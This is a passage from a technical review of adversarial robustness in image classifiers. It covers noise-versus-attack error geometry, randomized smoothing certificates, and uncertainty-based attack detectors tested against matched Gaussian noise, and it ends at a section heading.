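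Most of the results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. The plotted values are medians over groups of 50 images, so the formula works for typical images but could be far off for individual ones. PGD gives only an upper limit on the true distance to the nearest error, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

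Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of the input space. The two main slices each pass through a clean image, an error found with random noise, and an error found with a targeted attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 slice, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. On the ImageNet slice, the predicted distance was 0.246, and the attack found an error at 0.189. In both slices, the boundary looked nearly straight and the two errors lay in the same connected region.

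These two predictions are less precise than they look. The published noise error rate for the CIFAR-10 example is 0.21% at σ = 0.04, which would put the nearest error at a distance of 0.115. The stated prediction of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. For the ImageNet panda image, the noise error rate of 0.1% counts only images that the network labelled as a miniature poodle. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, noise with σ = 0.08 would cross it 38% of the time. The formula gives the right order of magnitude for a particular pair of classes, but the nearest error of any kind can be much closer.

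In another CIFAR-10 example, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. This rate predicts an error at a distance of 0.106, and PGD found one at 0.12. The network assigned the correct class a probability of 99.9995% on the clean image, and assigned the wrong class only 61.4% at the adversarial example. Moving another 0.07 in the same direction raised the wrong class's probability to 99%. As in the earlier entropy example, low confidence would reveal only an attack that stops close to the boundary.

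### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The half-space formula is an approximation for real networks. Ford and colleagues also use a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the network or the shape of its error set. Let x be a noisy copy of an image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around it, and let μ be the probability that x lies in E. Then for every distance ε,

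$$P\big[\text{distance from } x \text{ to } E \le \varepsilon\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For any μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. The median distance equals this bound when the error set is a half-space. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error.

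The theorem concerns the distance from *noisy* images to errors and does not prove that the clean image is close to one. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be correct everywhere within a distance of 5.71 from a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54 ± 0.07, so about 1% of noisy images would be errors. A typical noisy image would be only about 0.16 from the error set, as the theorem requires, while the clean image would be 5.71 away. Ruling out an error set like this for a real network requires measurements such as the PGD tests on clean images.

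Ford and colleagues also measured the distances in the theorem. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this median was close to the theoretical maximum. A network must therefore make fewer errors in noise to become much more robust around noisy images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by reducing those errors.

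### Noise as training and as a test of defences

If errors in noise and adversarial errors share a cause, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that it does, though training on Gaussian noise improved robustness to attack only moderately, and less than adversarial training did. One obstacle is that networks do not fully learn to handle noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

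The benefits also did not extend to every kind of disturbance. On ImageNet, training on noise raised average accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered average accuracy under simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. The shared cause therefore explains errors under noise-like changes much better than errors under image degradation in general.

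Ford and colleagues then tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. These defences made gradients uninformative, so standard attacks missed errors that were still there. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so their designers would have had reason to doubt them if they had run this test, which takes little computation.

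The check can also mislead, as an MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues shows. Adversarial training made the network robust to small L∞ perturbations, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack limited to changes of 0.3 cannot turn a black pixel white, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 will do so for about 5% of black pixels. The resulting boundary is far from flat, so robustness to small perturbations no longer implies robustness to noise.

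### Ordinary errors and adversarial errors

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial errors with errors on ordinary test images, which are different from errors on noisy images. They built a synthetic task in which a network has to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of numbers, its latent code, and computes the correct answer. This let them generate 66 million training images without labelling mistakes. They could also change the latent code gradually until the correct answer flipped, which gives an upper limit on an image's distance from the true boundary between the classes.

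Their network classified 98.75% of test images correctly, and most of its mistakes were on hard cases. Of the misclassified images, 53% lay within the smallest tested distance from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. People also found many of these crossings hard to spot. An adversarial pixel perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. It worked on almost any image, including curves with large and obvious loops, so the adversarial errors were spread over easy and hard cases much as the images themselves were.

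Kindermans and Staats attribute this to perturbations that leave the data manifold, the set of images that the drawing program can produce. When they let the attacker change only the latent code, so that every attacked image was still a valid drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. They then trained a network on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08, which has a typical length of 4.8 in their 60-by-60-pixel images. This network had an accuracy of 92.84% under the same pixel attack of length 0.15, and its remaining adversarial errors were mostly on curves near the true boundary.

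The results for perturbations the network wasn't trained on are a problem for any simple reading of the title of Ford and colleagues' paper. Very low error on clean test images did almost nothing to prevent adversarial examples, and the clean and adversarial errors fell on different images. But Ford and colleagues base their prediction on errors in noise, and the large benefit of noise training supports them. By their formula, an error rate below 3% at σ = 0.08 would put a flat boundary more than 0.15 away. The attack was also small enough for noise training to work unusually well. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of the images and doubled the attack's length to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy with noise training fell to 88.52%.

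Even after the network was trained on noise, PGD remained much more effective than Gaussian noise of the same length. Gaussian noise also moves inputs off the data manifold, so leaving the manifold doesn't identify an attack. Kindermans and Staats add that earlier defences based on the manifold performed poorly in practice, which they put down to the difficulty of learning it accurately for natural images.

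### From stability in noise to a guaranteed radius

Randomized smoothing turns the relation between noise and attacks into a defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g. To classify an input, g takes a vote among f's predictions on noisy copies of it:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

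Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the leading class and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of every other class. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class for every input within an L2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f gives the leading class to at least 90% of noisy copies, so no other class can receive more than 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, and no perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change the output of g. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise added to each copy is about 300 times that length.

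The proof looks for the classifier that would lose votes fastest as an attacker moves the input by δ. Among all classifiers that assign class A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, the worst case is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, class A still receives a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

With two classes, this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹($p_A$). If μ = 1 − $p_A$ is the error rate in noise, that limit equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the formula Ford and colleagues use. The formula estimates the distance to an error for the original network f, where the true distance may be shorter, but gives a guaranteed minimum distance for the smoothed classifier g.

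The guarantee therefore does not protect a system that computes R and then answers with a single run of f. It also depends on the exact voting rule. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examine systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the classifier has low confidence. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one class wins 90% of the rest, that class has only 9% of all votes. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula can then give a false guarantee. In one of their examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found predictions that changed within the radii calculated for a published confidence filter. A defender who combines smoothing with an uncertainty threshold has to include the discarded copies in the calculation.

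In practice, nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share. The method abstains if the bound is not above one half, and the chance of a false guarantee is at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting a class without computing a radius needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

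### The current state of certified results

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least r. The table gives results for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Method | Images tested | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a noise-trained network (2019) | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
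| Diffusion denoiser before a standard classifier (2022) | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Denoiser with further adversarial training (2025) | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The first row comes from Cohen and colleagues. The large improvement in the second row comes from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022). They removed most of the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to undo noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier without retraining either model. The third row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), who trained the classifier on images for which the denoiser had estimated the noise badly. With only 100 test images, their 74% has a standard error of more than four percentage points,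 so the lead at r = 0.5 is uncertain. The improvement at r = 3.0 is more convincing.

No single smoothed classifier achieves every figure in a row, because the best noise level depends on the radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows this on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, a standard method certified 57% of images at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.25. With σ = 1.0, it certified 32% at 0.5 and 14% at 1.25. The paper's own method chooses σ for each image and must also certify that this choice is constant nearby. At the same two radii, it certified 41% and 13% with the same classifier, and 45% and 18% after fine-tuning.

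Some methods avoid the noisy vote. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, so its guarantees are certain rather than highly probable and don't require thousands of runs per image. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, fit a normal distribution to each class in the features of a pretrained network and calculate the radius directly. They report competitive certified accuracy on ImageNet with little computation. The radii in all this work are still small. For example, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change 100 pixel values by only 25 brightness levels each.

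### Consequences for detection

A guaranteed radius does not indicate whether anyone has attacked the input, because the defender computes it around the image that arrives, which may already be perturbed. If a clean image has a radius of 0.64 and an attacker moves it by a distance of 2, the smoothed classifier may return the wrong class, possibly with a large radius. Abstention is not a reliable sign of attack either. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force the classifier to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie, but it also abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

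Guaranteed detection is possible, but it needs a different theorem. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. If a network's scores can change only at a limited rate, a perturbation of length ε that changes the prediction can produce only a limited margin for the wrong class. A detector that flags every input with a margin below that limit will catch every successful attack up to length ε, but it will also flag clean images near the decision boundary.

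Such detectors can wrongly flag many clean images. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the rate of change around each input. Their detectors caught every attack they tested within the size limit, and between 62% and 82% of these detections carried a formal guarantee. At a limit of ε = 0.5, however, one of the detectors also flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%, with at least 99% of attacks still detected. For a large ImageNet network at the smaller limit of ε = 0.1, the detector caught all attacks and flagged only 3.6% of clean images.

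Ford and colleagues' slices show adversarial errors and noise errors in the same region, but a detector may still be able to distinguish attacked inputs from noisy ones, because noise leaves most individual inputs outside that region. In the earlier example, the flat boundary is 0.23 from a CIFAR-10 image. An attack of length 0.30 ends 0.07 beyond the boundary, while Gaussian noise of the same total length moves the image only about 0.005 towards or away from it. If the defender then adds fresh noise with σ = 0.1 to each image, the prediction changes about 25% of the time for the attacked image and 1% of the time for the noisy one.

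A longer attack removes this difference. At a length of 0.47, the attacked image is as far beyond the boundary as the clean image was in front of it, and fresh noise changes each prediction 1% of the time. When images receive stronger noise, with σ = 0.1, about 1% end up in the wrong class, typically just past the boundary. Fresh noise of the same strength changes the predictions for these misclassified images about 37% of the time, so a detector that looks for unstable predictions would flag them more readily than images from either attack, even though they are harmless.

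## Bayesian networks whose uncertainty rises alike under attack and noise

A defender can also look for disagreement among plausible versions of a model, without adding noise. Rawat and colleagues measured this disagreement in four kinds of Bayesian network under both attack and Gaussian noise. It rose in much the same way under both, and they concluded that Bayesian networks are promising for detecting adversarial examples. But this result also counts against such a detector, because a score that rises equally under harmless noise cannot be used to distinguish an attacked image from a noisy one.

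The experiment builds on the idea that a Bayesian network should become less certain as an input moves away from the training data. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, had found some support for this on MNIST. They attacked an ordinary network and several dropout networks with FGSM steps of up to 0.5. The ordinary network gave wrong labels with high confidence, even when a 7 still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their predictive entropy was high and rose with the step size. Rawat and colleagues added three other kinds of Bayesian network and a direct comparison with noise.

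### Four networks and an attack on their average

Calculating a Bayesian network's distribution over its weights (the posterior) exactly is infeasible, so Rawat and colleagues used four approximations.

| Method | Approximation | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | An independent normal distribution for each weight, fitted by gradient descent | Two hidden layers of 1,200 units |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | An independent normal distribution for each weight, updated as each new piece of data comes in | Two hidden layers of 400 units |
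| Variational matrix Gaussian | A normal distribution over each layer's whole weight matrix, with correlated rows and columns | Two hidden layers of 400 units |
| MC dropout | Random removal of units at test time | Two convolutional layers and a layer of 500 units |

The networks differ in both architecture and approximation, so a difference in their results may come from either. Each prediction was an average over 100 samples. For probabilistic backpropagation, the samples were sets of output scores instead of sets of weights, because this method treats the outputs as normally distributed.

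Rawat and colleagues' version of FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction:

$$\nabla_x J(\bar p, y) = \frac{\sum_t p_t(y)\,\nabla_x J(p_t, y)}{\sum_t p_t(y)}$$

The attack weights each version t in proportion to $p_t(y)$, the probability that version gives to the correct class. A version that gives 0.9 has nine times the weight of one that gives 0.1, so the attack concentrates on versions that still classify the image correctly. Rawat and colleagues also tried weighting every version equally, and uncertainty behaved similarly. This is unsurprising for a single-step attack, which takes its gradient at the clean image. Nearly every version gives the correct class a high probability there, so the two weightings produce almost the same gradient.

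### Accuracy diverged but uncertainty did not

Accuracy fell rapidly under attack, even with changes that Rawat and colleagues describe as imperceptible. It fell gradually under Gaussian noise, with a marked drop only from σ = 0.5. In both experiments, however, predictive entropy, variation ratio and mutual information all rose with the size of the perturbation. They rose most sharply in the probabilistic backpropagation network, where uncertainty jumped even when the change was too small to see.

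Rawat and colleagues also plotted each image as a point, with the probability of the predicted class on one axis and mutual information on the other. Clean digits clustered at high probability and low mutual information. The plots for attacked images at ε = 0.5 and noisy images at σ = 0.5 looked alike.

Both perturbations have an L2 length of about 14 before clipping, which is large enough for anyone to notice. A perturbation of this size moves a typical pixel about halfway from black to white, and an MNIST digit itself has a length of only about 9, measured from a blank black image. The plots are therefore evidence about badly damaged digits, and the evidence for similarity at smaller sizes comes from the curves of uncertainty against perturbation strength.

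The plots may also exaggerate the similarity, because their attacked images came from running FGSM on a separately trained convolutional network. A perturbation computed for another model is less specific to the target network, which makes it more like noise. The curves do not have this problem, because their attacks used each Bayesian network's own gradient.

Clipping could have a similar effect. Rawat and colleagues clipped attacked images to the valid pixel range but mention no clipping for noisy ones. If an image is fully black and half of the gradient signs are negative, clipping shortens the attack from 14 to about 10, so unclipped noise would be about 40% longer. Some of the uncertainty under noise might come from this extra length.

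### Distance from the training data

Rawat and colleagues suggest that the networks treat adversarial perturbations as movement away from the training data. They measured the distance from each perturbed image to its nearest training image, at several perturbation strengths, to put attacks and noise on a common scale.

This distance depends mostly on the length of a perturbation and little on its direction. In 784 dimensions, most perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the line between an image and its nearest neighbour, so the perturbation's length and the original distance combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If a clean digit is 6 away from the nearest training image, a perpendicular perturbation of length 14 puts it about √(6² + 14²) = 15.2 away, whether the perturbation is adversarial or random. The measurement is consistent with uncertainty rising with distance, but it cannot show whether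 an adversarial direction adds to the uncertainty.

The results on pure noise are harder to reconcile with this idea. Rawat and colleagues generated three sets of noise images. When they drew pixel values uniformly, the networks were uncertain, as they should be. The other two sets imitated the statistics of MNIST, one by drawing each pixel separately from a normal distribution and the other by drawing all pixels together to preserve their correlations. The probabilistic backpropagation network was very confident on both of these sets. MC dropout gave high class probabilities to the correlated noise, which Rawat and colleagues attribute to its convolutional layers. The other networks also behaved unintuitively on these two sets.

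*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies a different problem but suggests a possible explanation. It points out that many pixels near the border are black in every MNIST image. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights attached to such a pixel are always multiplied by zero during training, so the data contain no information about them and their posterior is the same as the prior, the distribution assumed before training. If noise brightens the pixel at test time, each version of the model multiplies it by a different random weight. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead drives these weights towards zero, so the network ignores the pixel.

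Izmailov and colleagues tested a more general form of this argument with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that closely approximates the true posterior. They added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This noise hardly affected the ordinary network's accuracy, but it lowered the Bayesian network's.

Both FGSM and Gaussian noise brighten border pixels. FGSM does so even where the gradient is tiny, because it uses only the gradient's sign. Noise that matches the mean and variance of each MNIST pixel leaves the border pixels black, because they never vary in the training data. This could explain why the probabilistic backpropagation network was uncertain about slightly perturbed digits but confident about meaningless noise.

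This explanation is speculative, and it probably doesn't apply equally to all four networks, because Izmailov and colleagues report that MC dropout and variational inference with independent weights, the family that includes Bayes by Backprop, handle such shifts well. Where the explanation does apply, a simple check for brightened border pixels would catch many of the same images, and an attacker could avoid much of the rise in uncertainty by leaving the border unchanged.

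### From similarity to false alarms

A detector that flags high uncertainty would catch many attacked digits, but it would also reject many noisy digits that the networks classified correctly.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the uncertainty scores of clean images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the mean to 3. Noise of the same size also raises the mean to 3 in one case, but only to 1.5 in another.

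| Threshold | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Noisy images flagged (mean 3) | Noisy images flagged (mean 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 91% | 5% | 91% | 44% |
| 3.00 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 7% |
| 4.64 | 5% | under 0.001% | 5% | 0.1% |

The first column of percentages is the detection rate, and the others are false positive rates. Against clean images, the detector has a ROC-AUC of 98%. Against noisy images with a mean of 3, its ROC-AUC is 50%, because the detector flags attacked and noisy images equally often at every threshold. If noise has only half the effect, the ROC-AUC is 86%, but the detector still flags 44% of noisy images at the lowest threshold.

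Suppose 1,000 incoming images include 10 attacked ones and 100 noisy ones whose scores average 3. At the lowest threshold, the detector flags about 9 attacked images, 91 noisy ones and 45 clean ones, so only 6% of the flagged images are attacked. If the noisy images were clean instead, the figure would be about 16%.

If uncertainty depends only on the size of the perturbation, a threshold low enough to catch a subtle attack will also flag equally subtle noise. Noise as strong as σ = 0.5 is presumably rare in practice, but subtle noise is much more common.

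The similarity supports a detector of unusual inputs, which warns that a prediction may be unreliable without identifying the cause. This could be useful where, for example, the system can request another photograph. The confident predictions on MNIST-like noise are a serious weakness even for this purpose.

A small study of landmine images gives an example of the false-alarm problem. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty as the variance of the outputs over 100 dropout runs per image. One clean image had an uncertainty of 0.222. FGSM raised this to 0.555 at ε = 0.05, and PGD raised it to 5.614 at ε = 0.03. But a correctly classified noisy image had an uncertainty of 0.839, so any threshold that caught the FGSM image would also have flagged this one.

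The comparison is anecdotal. The noisy image showed a different object and came from the training set, and its noise was not matched to the attack. Four other noisy images had low uncertainty. The PGD value is also far too large to be a variance of probabilities, so Lekhak and colleagues presumably measured the variance of the logits. Their network applies dropout just before the last layer, so this variance grows with the activations in that layer and can be high even when every run confidently predicts the same class.

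### Stronger attacks and colour images

Rawat and colleagues did not test iterative attacks, colour images or attackers who knew about the detector. They also reported no ROC curves, so their results do not include a detection rate at any false positive rate.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) criticise the reliance on FGSM and MNIST. They retested Bayes by Backprop and MC dropout, and tested two other methods, on sets of half clean and half attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%.

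| Test set and method | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 75.0% | 35.3% |
| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 82.4% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% |

The FGSM scores are consistent with the finding that uncertainty rises under that attack, although the CIFAR-10 scores overstate the detector's performance because the networks still classified 26% to 37% of the attacked images correctly. Under PGD, every score is below 50%, so rejecting uncertain images removed clean ones before attacked ones. The rise that Rawat and colleagues observed may be specific to weak attacks. PGD was designed here only to cause errors, and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that attacks designed to change predictive entropy can also do so substantially with small perturbations.

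Feng and colleagues included Gaussian noise with σ equal to the attack's ε as a benchmark, and both methods scored above 99% on sets of half clean and half noisy images. This is good evidence that the networks remain accurate in noise, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate, because if a network classifies nearly every noisy image correctly, accuracy on the remaining images is high no matter which images the detector rejects.

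### Higher entropy in AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) tests a detector under several conditions missing from the MNIST experiment. It uses Tiny ImageNet, which contains small colour photographs of 200 kinds of object. The attacks include FGSM, PGD, patches that cover part of the image, geometric distortions, and "functional" attacks that change properties such as texture.

AEGIS processes an image in three stages. A network first estimates whether the image is clean or belongs to one of the five attack categories. AEGIS then makes ten altered copies, using changes such as flips, blur and JPEG compression, and passes them to an image classifier. It records how often the predicted class changes, how much the classifier's outputs differ between copies, how similar the copies' internal features are at each of two depths, and the average entropy of the predictions. A final classifier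 uses these five numbers to assign the image to one of the same six categories.

The final classifier outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_i$ for each category. The probability of category i and the overall uncertainty u are

$$p_i = \frac{e_i + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{6}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{6}(e_j + 1)$$

With no evidence, each category has a probability of 1/6 and u is 1. If one category has 54 units of evidence and the others have none, its probability is 55/60, or 92%, and u is 0.1.

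Boughdiri and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.23 for clean images, 1.12 for FGSM and 1.45 for PGD, with the other attacks in between. ROC-AUC averaged 91.8% over the five attacks and was 86.5% on a new combination of PGD and geometric distortion.

The entropy figures are not directly comparable with those of a Bayesian image classifier. Boughdiri and colleagues attribute them to the final classifier, which classifies types of attack rather than objects. High entropy could therefore mean that the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to attacks but splits it between FGSM and PGD.

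The figures are also hard to reconcile with the other results. The reported accuracy over the six categories is about 90%, and the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is about 6% on attacked images. These imply an average confidence of at least 82% on attacked images, which limits the average entropy over six categories to about 1.1 bits, but the reported average is 1.34. The entropy may instead describe the 200 object classes. It is also unclear how the final classifier learned to name five kinds of attack, since according to the paper it trained only on clean images.

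More importantly for detection, AEGIS has no matched-noise control. Its test set contains 10,000 clean images and 50,000 attacked ones, but none with Gaussian noise. The blur and compression inside the detector do not fill this gap because they test how the system responds to altered copies of an input, not how often it flags an input that arrives already blurred or noisy. The paper also gives no ε for FGSM or PGD, so readers cannot calculate the matching σ from it. For geometric attacks, the appropriate control would be random rotations and shifts of the same size.

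The high entropy therefore supports using AEGIS to separate these attacks from clean photographs, but ordinary noise might raise it just as much. Boughdiri and colleagues also did not test adaptive attacks, which try to evade the detector, and they list these as a remaining risk. The attacks they did test had full access to the image classifier.

*When Not to Classify* (2017) had already used such a control. It added Gaussian noise to unattacked images, with the same mean and variance as the FGSM perturbations, to make them harder to distinguish from attacked ones. The researchers also retrained the classifier on noisy images and computed new attacks against it, so their result applies to a system trained to handle such noise. They did not add noise to CIFAR-10 because they considered colour images already noisy.

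*Feature-Filter* (2021) tested its detector on ImageNet photographs with three kinds of noise, including Gaussian. In the best reported case, the detector correctly accepted close to 95% of images, but the test counted only noise that left the network's prediction unchanged. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that its detector can flag harmless noise and compression, but that training on harmless examples greatly reduces these false positives. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in a test with Gaussian noise from a standard set of degraded CIFAR images. That set uses preset noise levels, so the result is encouraging for ordinary image degradation but does not replace a comparison of attacks and noise at matched magnitude.

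## Dropout uncertainty tested against noise of equal size

Earlier in 2017, before Rawat and colleagues tested their Bayesian networks, Feinman and colleagues compared attacked images with images given random noise of matched size. They counted the noisy images as unattacked, so a detector that flagged harmless noise would score badly. For most attacks, dropout uncertainty was usually higher on an attacked image than on its noisy counterpart, which supports using it to detect attacks. For an attack that pushed images well past the decision boundary, uncertainty was usually lower on the attacked image.

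### Two scores for each image

Feinman and colleagues assume that an attack moves an image away from the set of realistic images. If the image lands far from the training images of the wrong class, a density measure should reveal it. If it lands near both those images and the decision boundary, dropout uncertainty should be high. An attacked image that lies near the wrong class's training images but far from the boundary may look normal on both measures, and Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that it would be very hard to detect.

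The first score is the dropout uncertainty defined earlier, measured over 50 runs per image. Each run randomly switches off half the units in the layers that use dropout, which are all near the end of the network.

The second score, kernel density, measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class that the network assigns to it. The comparison uses φ(x), the list of activations in the last hidden layer, instead of the pixels. If the network predicts class t, and $X_t$ is the set of training images in that class, the density is

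$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth h sets how close a training image must be to add much to the density sum. A training image with identical activations adds 1, one at distance h adds 0.37, and one at distance 2h adds 0.02. A low density means few training images of the predicted class produce similar activations.

The case for dropout uncertainty rests partly on a theoretical result that a dropout network approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) tested this on generated two-dimensional data. Dropout variance was much more uniform across the input space than the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, and did not rise away from the data as expected. If image classifiers behave the same way, high dropout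 uncertainty mainly indicates that an image is near a decision boundary, and is a weaker indicator of its distance from the training data.

### How the noise was matched

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. Feinman and colleagues attacked only test images that the network had classified correctly. They used FGSM and two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the network makes an error, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, which takes most images well past the boundary. Two other attacks change a few pixels by large amounts. JSMA repeatedly picks the pair of pixels with the most useful effect on the class scores, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack limits the number of changed pixels.

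*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* matched Gaussian noise to the FGSM and BIM perturbations by mean L2 length. Its released code gives the σ for each attack. On MNIST, σ was 0.310 for FGSM, 0.128 for BIM-A and 0.265 for BIM-B. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.039 for BIM-B. The code clips noisy pixels to the valid range. Without clipping, noise with σ = 0.310 would have a length of 8.7 on MNIST, while the FGSM perturbations averaged 6.22. Clipping removes roughly this difference, so the noise and the perturbations match in size in the images the network receives.

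For JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack, the control images had as many changed pixels as the adversarial images, but these were chosen at random and set to an extreme value. The controls therefore contain specks instead of Gaussian noise, and matching the number of changed pixels does not guarantee that the perturbations have equal L2 length.

The noise lowered accuracy slightly on MNIST, from 98.7% on clean images to 97.2% on noisy ones, and on CIFAR-10, from 82.6% to 79.2%. Accuracy on SVHN fell further, from 92.2% to 79.2%. A useful detector should let most of these noisy images through, since the network still classifies them correctly.

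### Each attacked image against its noisy copy

The table gives the percentage of attacked images that have higher dropout uncertainty than their clean originals, and the percentage that have higher uncertainty than the noisy versions of the same images. A value of 50% would mean that neither image in a pair tends to have higher uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST, above clean | MNIST, above noisy | CIFAR-10, above clean | CIFAR-10, above noisy |
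|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM-A (stops at the boundary) | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| BIM-B (continues past it) | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

Every attack except BIM-B made the network more uncertain about the attacked image than about the noisy version in most pairs. The evidence is strongest for BIM-A on MNIST, where this happened in 99.5% of pairs. These perturbations were small, and noise of the same size would hardly have affected the network. The evidence is much weaker for FGSM on CIFAR-10, where the network was no more uncertain about nearly a third of the attacked images than about their noisy versions.

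These shares show how often uncertainty was higher but not by how much. They also come from comparing two versions of the same image, which is easier than what a detector has to do. A detector must distinguish an attacked photograph of one object from a noisy photograph of another, and some images are far more ambiguous than others even before they are perturbed.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the logarithm of the uncertainty varies between images with a standard deviation of 2. For the same image, it is higher under attack than under noise by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacked image is then more uncertain than its own noisy version about 98% of the time, but more uncertain than the noisy version of a different image only 64% of the time. The second figure is the ROC-AUC, which measures how well a threshold works.

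### Stopping at the boundary or continuing past it

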